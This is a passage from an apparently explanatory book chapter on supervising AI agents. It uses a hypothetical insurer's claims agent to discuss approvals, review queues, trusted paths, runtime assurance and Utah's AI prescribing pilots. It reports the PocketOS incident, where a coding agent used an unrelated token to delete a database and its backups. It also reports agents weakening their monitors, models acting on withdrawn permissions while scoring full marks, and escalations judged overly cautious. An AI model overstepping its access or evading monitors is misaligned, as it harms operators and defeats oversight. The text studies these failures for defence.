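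Russell and colleagues point out that designers can write specific instructions only for exceptions they expect. The insurer therefore also needs a default rule that sends a person any claim that fits none of its categories.

### From pause to resumption

Suppose the suitcase broke on 8 June and the customer's policy began on 5 June. The agent misreads the form as 3 June and proposes to refuse the claim, but a coded check finds 8 June in the airline's damage report. The claim then goes through seven steps:

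1. The system pauses the claim, so no letter or payment goes out. Other claims continue.
2. It saves the extracted facts, the policy version, the steps completed and the proposed refusal in a database. The agent's conversation history is a poor substitute, because nobody can easily search or check it.
3. It assigns the claim to one named handler who has authority to decide it, with a deadline and a deputy. A claim offered to a whole team can sit untouched while each member expects another to take it.
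4. It shows the handler both dates, with images of the two documents, and the options: pay $310, refuse, or ask the customer.
5. It records the handler's choice and reason, the time, and the evidence that the handler saw.
6. It checks that the facts behind the verdict still hold.
7. It resumes from the saved point, or ends the process if the verdict calls for that.

A reviewer's verdict has to control what the agent does next. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a system can record a rejection and still leave the rejected action open to the agent. Documentation from UiPath, an automation company, describes one way to tie the verdict to the agent's behavior. For each verdict a reviewer can give, the designer must choose whether the agent continues or stops.

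Resuming can also cause a duplicate payment. If the payment system doesn't reply, it may have failed, or it may have paid and the reply was lost. Oracle warns that restarting such a workflow from the beginning can duplicate payments. Jarmak recommends recording the intended action before attempting it and using the same identifier for every retry, so that the payment system can recognise a repeated request. If it can't, someone has to check the bank records before the agent tries again.

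### When nobody answers

The insurer should decide in advance what happens if the handler misses the deadline. Releasing the agent's decision is the worst default. In the earlier example, the agent is wrong on 14% of the 1,000 claims a day below the threshold, so automatic release would cost an average of $28 a claim to save a $5 review. It would also happen mostly on the busiest days. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, likewise objects that a control which lets actions through when no reviewer is free stops working under load.

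The framework's alternative is to deny the action by default. For the insurer, this must mean holding the claim, because sending a refusal letter is also an action. The claim could pass to the deputy after four hours and to a manager the next morning, and the insurer could message the customer about when to expect an answer.

Some reviews finish too late to stop the action. Suppose the insurer sends payments in a batch at 6 p.m., and a handler can remove a payment until then. If a doubtful payment enters the batch at 5 p.m. and the average review takes two hours, the money will usually be sent before the review ends. *SARC* lists four remedies: more reviewers, fewer escalations, a ban on that type of action, and denial by default.

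### Approvals that go stale

The facts are also more likely to change during a longer wait. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a claims agent that may approve payments below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a payment of $4,800, and a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200 before the money is sent. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer authorises the payment.

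Their remedy is to separate an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is permission to act on it now. The allowance depends on the facts, rules and authority behind the approval. If any of these changes, the allowance lapses and the system decides again. The allowance stays lapsed even if the estimate later returns to $4,800. The system can allow an action, allow it under monitoring, ask for evidence, escalate, pause or deny. A seventh response, rollback, repairs an action that has already taken effect.

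Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, each a fixed sequence of events with no live AI model. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated the approval for an action. The system held 14 of these actions before they took effect. The other action had gone ahead while its approval was still valid, so the system had to correct it afterwards. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals caught none of the 15.

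The extra safety required more human work, as escalations rose from five to 14 of the 43 proposed actions. The system also unnecessarily held one of 15 clean cases because the amount had changed, even though it hadn't crossed any limit. A cruder version that treated every change to a file as relevant made 23 fresh decisions on the 42 cases, compared with 19 for the selective version. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, the cruder version made 74 fresh decisions and the selective version made none.

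A scripted replay like this can show that the rules produce the intended result every time on the cases their designers imagined, but not how often approvals go stale in a real business or how many more reviewers the design would need. The comparison was also easy, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. A simple check of the amount just before payment would have caught the $7,200 estimate too.

The problem also occurs with live models, not just scripts. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), five models used LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, to update support tickets. LangChain paused each update for approval. During the pause, the experimenter changed a fact on which permission depended. When approval arrived, LangChain carried out the update without checking that fact again. All 28 such updates went through without valid authority, and adding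 a recheck stopped all 28. Because the experimenter caused every change, these results show how the software handles a stale approval, not how common stale approvals are.

Asking the agent to recheck is unreliable. In another part of Santos-Grueiro's study, each model faced 36 changes of this kind. With no warning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 tasks without valid authority, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25. A prompt notice of the change cut these to zero for Sonnet 5.5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models instead had a tool to look up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always used it and made only two unauthorised changes, but Sonnet 5.5 still made 22.

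The payment system should recheck the approval and pay in a single operation, because the facts can change between separate operations. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the added protection took less than a millisecond on average, which is trivial compared with waiting for a person.

A company can also give each approval an expiry time. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) simulated five self-adjusting computer systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given had become wrong eight simulation steps later. The paper's method sets each expiry time by dividing the distance from the limit by the recent rate of change. It cut the share of approvals that became wrong to between 0% and 1.8%, although some of that reduction may come from blocking more actions. If the estimate for the $4,800 claim had been moving by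 $100 a day, the approval would last two days, because the claim is $200 below the limit. The method fails when a value jumps, as it does from $4,800 to $7,200, so the insurer would still need the final check.

### How a queue fails

Waiting times can grow suddenly even when reviewers have spare capacity. Take one reviewer who can decide ten cases an hour, with cases arriving at random and taking varying times. The standard single-server model gives:

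average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When arrivals rise 19%, from eight to 9.5 an hour, the average time a case spends waiting and under review quadruples, from half an hour to two hours. At ten an hour the queue grows without limit, because the reviewer cannot recover time spent idle when no case was waiting. A queue that starts empty every morning will have shorter delays than these long-run averages, but one that carries over from day to day will approach them.

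Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that also takes account of how much cases differ:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average handling time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average. In the first example ρ is 0.8, c² is 1 and the handling time is 6 minutes. The wait is 24 minutes, or 30 including the review.

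Suppose AI makes most cases easier, so that 95% take 3 minutes, while the other 5% take an hour. The average handling time falls slightly, from 6 minutes to 5.85. But with the same eight arrivals an hour, the average time in the system rises from 30 minutes to 63, because every hour-long case delays the cases behind it. A manager who tracks only handling time would miss this increase and report an improvement.

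Cases take much less time with a team sharing one queue than with a single reviewer. With ten reviewers and ten times as many cases, the average time per case is about 7 minutes at 80% of capacity and 16 minutes at 95%. The single-reviewer figures are therefore too high for ordinary luggage claims, but they are realistic for exceptions that only one person has the authority or knowledge to decide, such as a conflict between two policy clauses.

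Congestion also changes how people review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer with a long queue reasonably checks fewer cases and spends less time on each, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. Some missed errors then return as extra work. If a handler cuts a check from 6 minutes to 4, but an extra 5% of cases come back and take an hour each to fix, the average case takes 7 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, that is more than an hour of work every hour. The model is theoretical, and an organisation would need its own rework figures to know whether shorter checks would overload its reviewers in this way.

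The UK's Department for Work and Pensions had more exceptions to review than its assigned staff could handle. The department pays Carer's Allowance to people who look after someone with a disability and earn less than a weekly limit. The tax authority alerts it when a carer may have earned too much. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that the department examined only about half of these alerts from 2019 to 2024. A carer who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole week's allowance, so a year of overpayment left a debt of about £4,000. In 2023–24, the department identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000.

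The alerts gave the department the information, but its selection algorithm favoured those expected to uncover the most overpayment, and carers' debts grew while other alerts went unexamined. The department told the BBC that it was "drafting in extra staff" to deal with the backlog. If unexamined cases get worse with time, an organisation has to consider the harm caused by delay when it decides how many reviewers to employ.

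### Limits on each reviewer's load

Organisations can prevent such a backlog by limiting reviewers' load before the queue forms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, proposes a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the process down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

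Each organisation sets its own limits on how many exceptions a handler reviews. For example, if a routine check takes 6 minutes, a handler can do ten an hour, and an insurer might cap the load at 80% of that, or eight. It might cap difficult exceptions, which take 15 minutes, at three an hour. If 1,000 routine claims a day go to handlers, 15 people working seven hours each could just clear them at full capacity, but the insurer needs 18 under the cap. The three extra people keep the queue short and give handlers time for an unexpectedly hard case.

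The insurer can also use the cap to estimate how many more handlers a new escalation rule requires. A rule that adds 200 routine exceptions a day requires about four. If the insurer introduces the rule without hiring them, it has in effect decided that other cases will wait longer or receive less scrutiny.

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together:

- the age of the cases in the queue
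- approvals per hour
- how long reviewers keep each case open
- how often the system escalates and how often reviewers overrule it
- the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch

A single measure can mislead. A falling queue looks like good news until the time spent on each case turns out to have halved.

Reid and colleagues' three responses do not suit every business equally well. Pausing a programming agent stops it from producing more code to review, but customers keep filing claims for broken suitcases while an insurer's claims agent is paused, so the pause only moves those claims to another queue. The insurer can slow payments for a day or two and tell customers about the delay, but it needs trained handlers in reserve for anything longer. Reid and colleagues present these limits as guidance and report no trial of them, though queueing arithmetic supports the basic idea of keeping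 some capacity free.

### People for the exceptions only

Companies often justify automation by saying that machines will handle routine cases and people will handle only the exceptions. This can work well. *Agent-MD* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) used the same division in a study of how clay dries out, but with a language model reviewing the exceptions. Fixed rules ran 120 rounds of molecular simulation across 15 combinations of material and humidity, and only one combination needed review. Software checked the language model's proposals before they could take effect, and a scientist decided matters that needed scientific approval.

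That workflow had explicit rules for when a result was stable enough to accept, and it saved states it could restart from. One review in 15 shows that the rules usually produced a decision, but not that the other 14 decisions were right. An insurer has less exact rules and many more kinds of input, which creates three difficulties.

Exceptions take longer than ordinary cases. If the 1,000 escalated claims need 12 minutes each instead of 6, they take 200 hours a day. The insurer then needs at least 29 handlers, not the 15 it would estimate from the average claim. That is still far fewer than the 143 it would need to review every claim.

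Besides losing skill, as already discussed, handlers who see only exceptions forget what a normal claim looks like. A handler who spends all day on disputed suitcase claims may start to treat an honest but untidy claim as suspicious. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping a proportion of ordinary decisions for people. Adding 50 ordinary claims to the handlers' daily work would cost the insurer about $250 a day.

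Silent errors are the most serious difficulty because they never become exceptions. Even if handlers resolved every exception correctly, the 60 wrong decisions a day that score above the earlier threshold would still take effect. Their outcomes may also look like successes. In Santos-Grueiro's customer-service tests, agents changed accounts after permission had been withdrawn, but received full marks under the benchmark's official scoring because the database ended up in the expected state.

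People can therefore limit themselves to exceptions as long as something else looks for errors in the cases that raised none. For the insurer, that means using independent records and random samples of released decisions. A drop in exceptions could mean that the agent has improved or that a check has stopped working, so the insurer can't rely on that number alone.

### Turning repeated exceptions into rules

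Some exceptions recur so often that human review adds little. Suppose the agent misreads the date on the airline's new damage form in 50 claims a day, and a date check catches them. Handlers will correct each one in the same way, at a total cost of $250 a day. An engineer could eliminate these exceptions by writing a rule that reads the form's dates correctly.

The insurer can find candidates like this by recording why each case left the normal process and what the reviewer decided. Russell and colleagues describe early efforts to mine workflow logs for the same purpose. Oracle suggests treating a high escalation rate as a possible sign that a workflow needs better input checks or a different boundary for automation.

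The date rule is safe because anyone can compare it with the form. A rule that copies reviewers' judgement is riskier, because even hundreds of identical verdicts may reflect only one person's reading of the policy. Suppose one handler wrongly believes that the policy excludes all broken frames, and refuses three valid claims a day. If an engineer turns the pattern in these verdicts into a rule for all 50 such claims, the insurer will wrongly refuse 50 customers a day, at a cost of $10,000, and the claims will no longer reach a handler who might disagree.

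DWP made a comparable mistake without any AI. Its regulations allowed staff to average a carer's earnings over time, so one week of high earnings did not have to end the allowance. In 2020 it issued internal guidance that greatly restricted averaging, and staff told Sayce that it then almost never happened. Sayce found the guidance inconsistent with the regulations. According to *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance*, the department will reassess overpayments affected by unclear guidance in place from 2015 to summer 2025, and reduce debts or refund money.

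Before the insurer adopts a rule from past exceptions, someone with authority over the policy should check it against the policy's wording. Handlers who have not seen the earlier verdicts should then decide a new set of cases. If they agree with the rule on 149 in a row, about three days' worth, the insurer can rule out a disagreement rate above 2%, though the handlers could still share a misunderstanding. The rule also needs an owner and a review date, since the airline may change its form again. The system should record which rule decided each claim so that, if a rule turns out to be wrong, the insurer can find every customer it affected without reopening ten years of files.

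## Trusted operating paths

The insurer now has coded checks, a confidence threshold, daily samples and a procedure for exceptions. It can combine them in a trusted operating path, which is a limited set of actions and conditions approved in advance. Within that path, the AI acts without approval of each step. The insurer can withdraw this permission at any time.

Some products already offer a simple version of a trusted operating path. Anthropic lets users of its desktop app set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. An insurer whose agent moves money also has to limit the data and amounts involved, enforce those limits outside the model, keep records, provide a fallback, and decide in advance what will end the agent's permission.

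### A path for luggage claims

Suppose that each day the agent proposes to pay 2,000 claims for damaged luggage with a printed receipt, and to refuse another 300. The insurer could write this path:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Actions | Pay the customer's registered account, or ask the customer for a document |
| Data | Read the claim file, the policy and the airline's damage report |
| Amounts | At most $500 per claim, 150 payments an hour and $500,000 a day |
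| Conditions | A printed receipt, a loss date in the airline's report that the policy covers, a score of at least 97.5%, and no more than two claims by this customer in a year |
| Enforcement | The payment system checks every rule in ordinary code and rejects any other payment |
| Records | The evidence, the proposed payment, and the versions of the model and rules, for every claim |
| Fallback | A handler decides the claim, and no money moves in the meantime |
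| Withdrawal | A payment outside the limits, good evidence of an error rate above 1%, or a new model or damage form |

The agent cannot refuse a claim on this path, because the insurer would rarely discover a wrong refusal. If the agent misreads the suitcase receipt and proposes a refusal, the claim goes to a handler. Reviewing the 300 proposed refusals costs $1,500 a day. If 0.5% of the 2,000 payments are wrong, the errors cost $2,000 a day, whereas reviewing every payment would cost $10,000.

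The limits also cap the damage from a failure nobody predicted. Even if the agent paid the maximum on every claim, it could send no more than $75,000 in an hour. If the insurer needed 20 minutes to notice and stop it, the loss would be at most $25,000. This figure does not depend on the agent's error rate, so the insurer can calculate it without testing the model.

### Trusted limits and an untrusted model

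*Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, calls a component trusted only if engineers have both verified it and protected it from unverified components. In the presentation, an "enforcer" intercepts a controller's unsafe actions and replaces them with safe ones. The enforcer needs protection as well as verification, because a bug or an attack elsewhere could corrupt it or make it act too late.

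An insurer's $500 limit on an agent's payments can fail if the agent can edit the file that stores the limit, or if the check finishes after the bank has sent the money. Agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them, as ABC News reported in October 2026, so the limits must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

The trusted part of a trusted path is therefore the code around the model. The same model can settle luggage claims on the path while handlers decide every medical claim it processes. When a supplier replaces the model, the $500 limit still applies, but the insurer has to estimate the new model's error rate.

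### The flight-control original

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then detected that the aircraft was about to crash. It rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

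This is the original form of runtime assurance. The unverified primary controller here was a person, but it could be a neural network. In the Simplex design, the monitor switches control to a simpler, verified backup. In another family of designs, the monitor changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. An insurer would normally want the switch to a backup, because if its software reduced a $900 payment to the $500 limit, the customer would be underpaid and the claim might close.

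The monitor has to act before the aircraft crosses a limit. Engineers write each limit as a function φ of the system's state x, which must never be negative. The states that currently respect every limit form the constraint set:

C_A = {x : φ_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

The safe set, C_S, contains only those states in the constraint set from which the system can stay within the limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres per second) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres, so the backup has to start braking at least that far from the wall.

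The insurer's daily limit of $500,000 works the same way. Suppose the bank has sent $480,000 and will send another $30,000 overnight that the insurer can no longer cancel. The insurer is still under its limit but is certain to exceed it. Its payment system should therefore count each payment toward the limit when it approves the payment, not when the bank sends the money.

The design saves a great deal of verification because engineers check the monitor and the backup once and need not repeat the work when the primary controller changes or becomes more complex. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that run time assurance supplements confidence in the primary controller but does not replace it. For example, an insurer whose agent constantly triggers the fallback would operate safely but automate very little.

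### Where the analogy breaks down

The collision system can use an exact definition of danger because the aircraft either will or will not hit the ground. Some of the insurer's limits are equally exact. Code can detect a payment of $501, a second payment for the same item, or a loss outside the policy dates, but no formula separates wrong judgements about wear and tear from right ones. The insurer gets a guarantee that the coded limits will hold, but only a statistical estimate of how reliable the agent's decisions are within them.

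Human handlers are also a weaker backup than a pull-up manoeuvre, because they may miss the error that caused the transfer and can run out of time. Withdrawing the luggage path would send them 2,000 more claims a day, or 200 hours of work, enough to occupy 29 handlers. If only 15 are free, they can decide 1,050 of these claims each day, and the queue grows by 950. The insurer should therefore limit the path to the number of claims its handlers could absorb while engineers repair a fault, or accept in advance that customers will wait.

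Unlike an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, the insurer can hold a luggage claim overnight without much harm. A simple hold is easy to build and test, so it is closer to a verified backup than the handler who decides the claim the next morning. A hold works only where waiting is safe, so it would not suit an urgent prescription.

Hobbs and colleagues also point out that a safety guarantee depends on a mathematical model, and fails if the real system differs significantly from it. Customers can react to a payment rule, whereas the ground does not react to a collision system. Once people learn that the insurer pays claims below $500 without review, some may claim $490 for a $200 suitcase, which would pass the amount limit. The insurer can watch for a sudden rise in claims between $450 and $500, and add that to its reasons for withdrawal.

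### Fast and slow paths

Varun Raj's O'Reilly article argues against a synchronous check on every step and proposes sorting steps into fast and slow paths. Fast paths are for routine work within already authorised limits, such as searching approved data, using a tool within its permissions, or reasoning that the system can redo. The control system can narrow or withdraw this permission. Slow paths, which make the agent wait for a decision, cover actions that affect customers or outside systems, access to sensitive data, unfamiliar uses of tools, and any move from giving advice to acting.

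Raj calls slow paths "intentionally rare", but they would be common at the insurer. Every claim ends in a payment or a refusal, so one step in four, or 10,000 steps a day, would be slow. The scheme still works if a slow path need not involve a person. Code can check a $310 payment against the path's rules almost instantly, and only payments that fail have to wait for a handler. The insurer mainly needs to distinguish steps that need a check before they take effect from steps it can examine later.

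When the system's behaviour starts to look wrong, Raj prefers to tighten its limits rather than stop it. The control system might raise the confidence threshold, remove a tool, narrow the data that the agent can search, or send more cases to people. These adjustments suit a gradual decline, but they have drawbacks. In the earlier example of confidence scores, raising the threshold from 97.5% to 99% would send another 1,000 claims a day to handlers, which is 100 hours of work. Raj argues for the design as an architect and gives no measurements of how well it performs.

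### Permissions that depend on a score

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes how to build such a system with AWS products. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in testing, and its permissions depend on a score out of 100.

| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval of high-risk actions |
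| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with audit afterwards |

The score covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. An agent rises a tier if its score stays more than five points above the bottom of the new tier for all 50 actions. It falls if its score drops to the bottom of its current tier. The five-point gap keeps an agent near a boundary from constantly moving up and down. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a separate minimum or if the system detects an attempt to plant instructions in its input.

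A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the agent's tier. It blocks any call that no rule permits, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions. It also hides tools that the tier forbids, since an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never been shown. An operator can block every tool with one emergency rule, typically within seconds. These controls follow the flight-control principle well because none of them depends on the model behaving correctly.

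The scoring is weaker because it sets no separate minimum for accuracy. An agent that scored 100 on everything else could reach the top tier's promotion mark of 96 with an accuracy score of 84, and stay there until its accuracy fell to 64. A real agent that inaccurate would probably lose points elsewhere, but the weights don't guarantee it. At the insurer, a 16% error rate would cost $32 a claim. An accuracy minimum, like the one AWS sets for safety, would fix this.

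Fifty actions is also a short record. If the agent makes a dozen tool calls to settle one claim, the window covers about four claims. Even 50 claims without an error would rule out only error rates above 5.8%, and the luggage path would process 50 claims in 36 minutes. A short window is useful for demotion, where speed matters, but promotion needs the much larger labelled samples that a release rule requires. AWS presents its weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no results from using them.

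The top tier also has no bounded path, because it grants "full access." The insurer has no reason to let the luggage agent change bank details, however good its record is.

### How Utah extends trust to prescribing software

Utah is applying a staged design to medical decisions. Nolla Health's AI may prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to adults without a visit to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the three stages:

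1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The state relaxes the review in stages, but the narrow limits on what the AI may do stay the same. The AI can choose only treatments that people have approved in advance, and it bases its choice on photographs of the face and structured answers. It cannot prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company for 12 months to the services in its proposal and forbids it to exclude liability for harm from the AI's output.

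Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96%, clinicians would disagree with the AI about four times in the first 100 patients. Even 100 prescriptions without a disagreement would rule out only disagreement rates above 3%, and the state would learn almost nothing about a harmful reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, so continuing to review every case would be hard to pay for.

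Another Utah pilot sets numbers that the AI has to reach. The Utah Department of Commerce allows the company Legion to renew some existing psychiatric prescriptions. In the first 250 requests, physicians must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. In the next 1,000, which they review afterwards, agreement must exceed 99%, which allows nine. If cases are independent, the chances of passing are:

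| True agreement rate | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second stage is a demanding test, but patients are already receiving the prescriptions by then. An AI with 97% agreement has about a one in eight chance of reaching that stage, where it would issue about 30 disputed renewals if the state waited for all 1,000 reviews. The insurer should set its own test to stop at the tenth disagreement instead of counting disagreements at the end.

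Regardless of its average performance, the AI on Legion's path must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human.

A third pilot shows that promotion does not have to be automatic. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and after seven months physicians were still authorising every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. They judged 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious.

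Some of that disagreement was between the doctors. When a second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned, the share of renewals approved by at least one physician rose to 97%. That figure is biased in the AI's favor because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, some of which another doctor might have questioned. Disagreement between doctors also makes it hard to set a numerical standard. If two physicians agree with each other only 95% of the time, no AI can reliably reach 98% agreement with whichever one is on duty.

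Doctronic's founders say they can tune the system to approve more renewals, which would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence.

The state can withdraw its permission at once, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. It also requires the company to report agreement rates every month. People may still disagree about when to use that power to withdraw. In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of it only after the launch. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

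In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The pilots provide a good model for granting permission in stages, but so far little evidence about how well the AI performs without a physician.

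### Supervision by interruption

Programmers who use Claude Code have extended trust less formally. Experienced users approved all actions automatically in more than 40% of sessions, but they also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often as new users. According to Anthropic, new users approve each action before it runs, so they seldom need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in to redirect it. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

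The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same data, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions also had reasons other than correction. In Anthropic's analysis, Claude attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users having received enough help to continue alone.

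Human involvement also fell as the work became harder. On Anthropic's public service, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it is unknown whether it stopped at the right moments.

Among Anthropic staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, but Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and the staff may have become better at giving instructions.

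The insurer cannot copy this method directly. A programmer watches one agent, or a few, and can test the code before releasing it. The claims agent makes about seven decisions a minute, day and night, and each payment is final within moments, so nobody can watch it and interrupt in time. The insurer has to decide in advance what would make a sensible supervisor interrupt, and write it into the path as a coded limit or a reason for withdrawal.

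### Permitted steps that cause harm together

A path can allow every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose the insurer lets its agent update a customer's bank details and pay claims up to $500. A fraudster who has stolen a customer's password asks the agent to change the account number on Monday and claims for a suitcase on Tuesday. Both actions are within the rules, but together they send the money to the fraudster. The luggage path avoids this because the agent cannot change bank details.

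Repeating a permitted action can also do harm. A customer might claim $400 for a suitcase's wheels, $400 for its handle and $400 for its frame, and each claim would fall under the $500 limit. The limit must therefore apply to the total paid for an item as well as to each payment.

Short lists of actions make such combinations easier to find. Twelve permitted actions allow 144 possible two-step sequences and 1,728 three-step sequences, while four actions allow 16 and 64, few enough for a small team to consider one by one. This difference is a strong reason to create several narrow paths instead of one broad one. The counts understate the problem because they ignore differences in amounts, customers and timing.

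Agents can also combine their permissions. A low-tier agent could bypass its own limits by delegating an action to a high-tier one. AWS's design prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

Coded limits stop only the combinations that somebody anticipated. To find others, the insurer's sample should sometimes include everything the agent did for one customer over a year, because a handler who sees the three suitcase payments separately would probably approve them all.

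### Actions that are harder to undo than they look

Designers often give reversible actions more freedom, as in Raj's fast paths, so an irreversible action mislabeled as reversible misses a check it needed. Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible depends on such labels. Claude assigned them from the context of single calls, and Anthropic could not see the wider systems its customers had built.

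Whether the insurer can undo an action depends on the systems around it. Anyone can reopen a closed claim, but if another program sends letters overnight for every closed claim, the insurer must reopen it by that evening to stop the letter. A payment is also reversible in principle, but if the insurer recovers only 60% of mistaken payments, a $500 error costs $200 on average, plus the cost of trying to recover the money.

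The label should therefore include a time limit and a success rate, and the insurer should measure both. It could send 20 test payments to its own accounts, try to recall them after an hour and after a day, and treat the action as irreversible from when recalls start to fail. AWS recommends recording a system's state before each action so that operators can restore it, but the record is useful only if the agent cannot damage it.

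### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, lost its database and recent backups. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming agent Cursor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private copy of the system for tests, when its credentials failed to match. Instead of stopping, it searched unrelated files, found an access token, and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

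PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying the company did not know the token had authority over everything it kept with Railway, its hosting provider, including permission to delete stored data. The most recent backup still available was three months old. The OECD incident monitor's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data from backups kept elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

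Most of the details come from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers, but the sequence of events is a clear test of the idea. On PocketOS's intended path, the agent would work in the test environment and the token would manage domains, but nothing enforced either limit. The agent could read files outside its task, the token had far more authority than it needed, and Railway's interface deleted the data without asking for confirmation. The backups failed as a fallback because the same command could destroy them.

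The deletion command would have failed, whatever the agent was trying to do, if its token had only allowed it to change domains. More careful supervision would not have helped, because the deletion took nine seconds. A person watching the screen would barely have had time to read the command, and an emergency stop that works "within seconds" might have come too late. A confidence threshold would have stopped the agent only if its confidence in the plan had been low.

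The insurer can apply the same test to its luggage path. Its engineers should log in with the agent's permissions, search for every password, token and file they can reach, and check what each one allows them to do. If a forgotten spreadsheet contains an administrator's password for the payment system, the agent can pay out as much as the administrator can. The agent's own credential should not allow payments above $500, and the records and backups should belong to an account the agent cannot access.

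## Decisions that need individual review

The luggage path lets the agent pay claims but sends every proposed refusal to a handler, because the insurer would rarely discover a wrong one. Customers might also want a handler because they feel that a company should not turn them down until a person has looked at their case, however rarely its software is wrong. This is the main objection to relying on thresholds, samples and trusted paths, and better statistics cannot fully resolve it.

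### The objection from the individual case

The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The insurer owes each customer a decision based on the facts of that customer's claim.
2. An error rate describes a group of claims. A released-error rate of 0.67% does not show whether the suitcase claim was decided correctly.
3. The insurer knows in advance that releasing decisions at this rate will wrong some customers, and that nobody will have looked at their claims.
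4. It therefore cannot justify a wrong refusal to the customer by citing the rate.
5. Only a person's review of every claim can give customers what they are owed.

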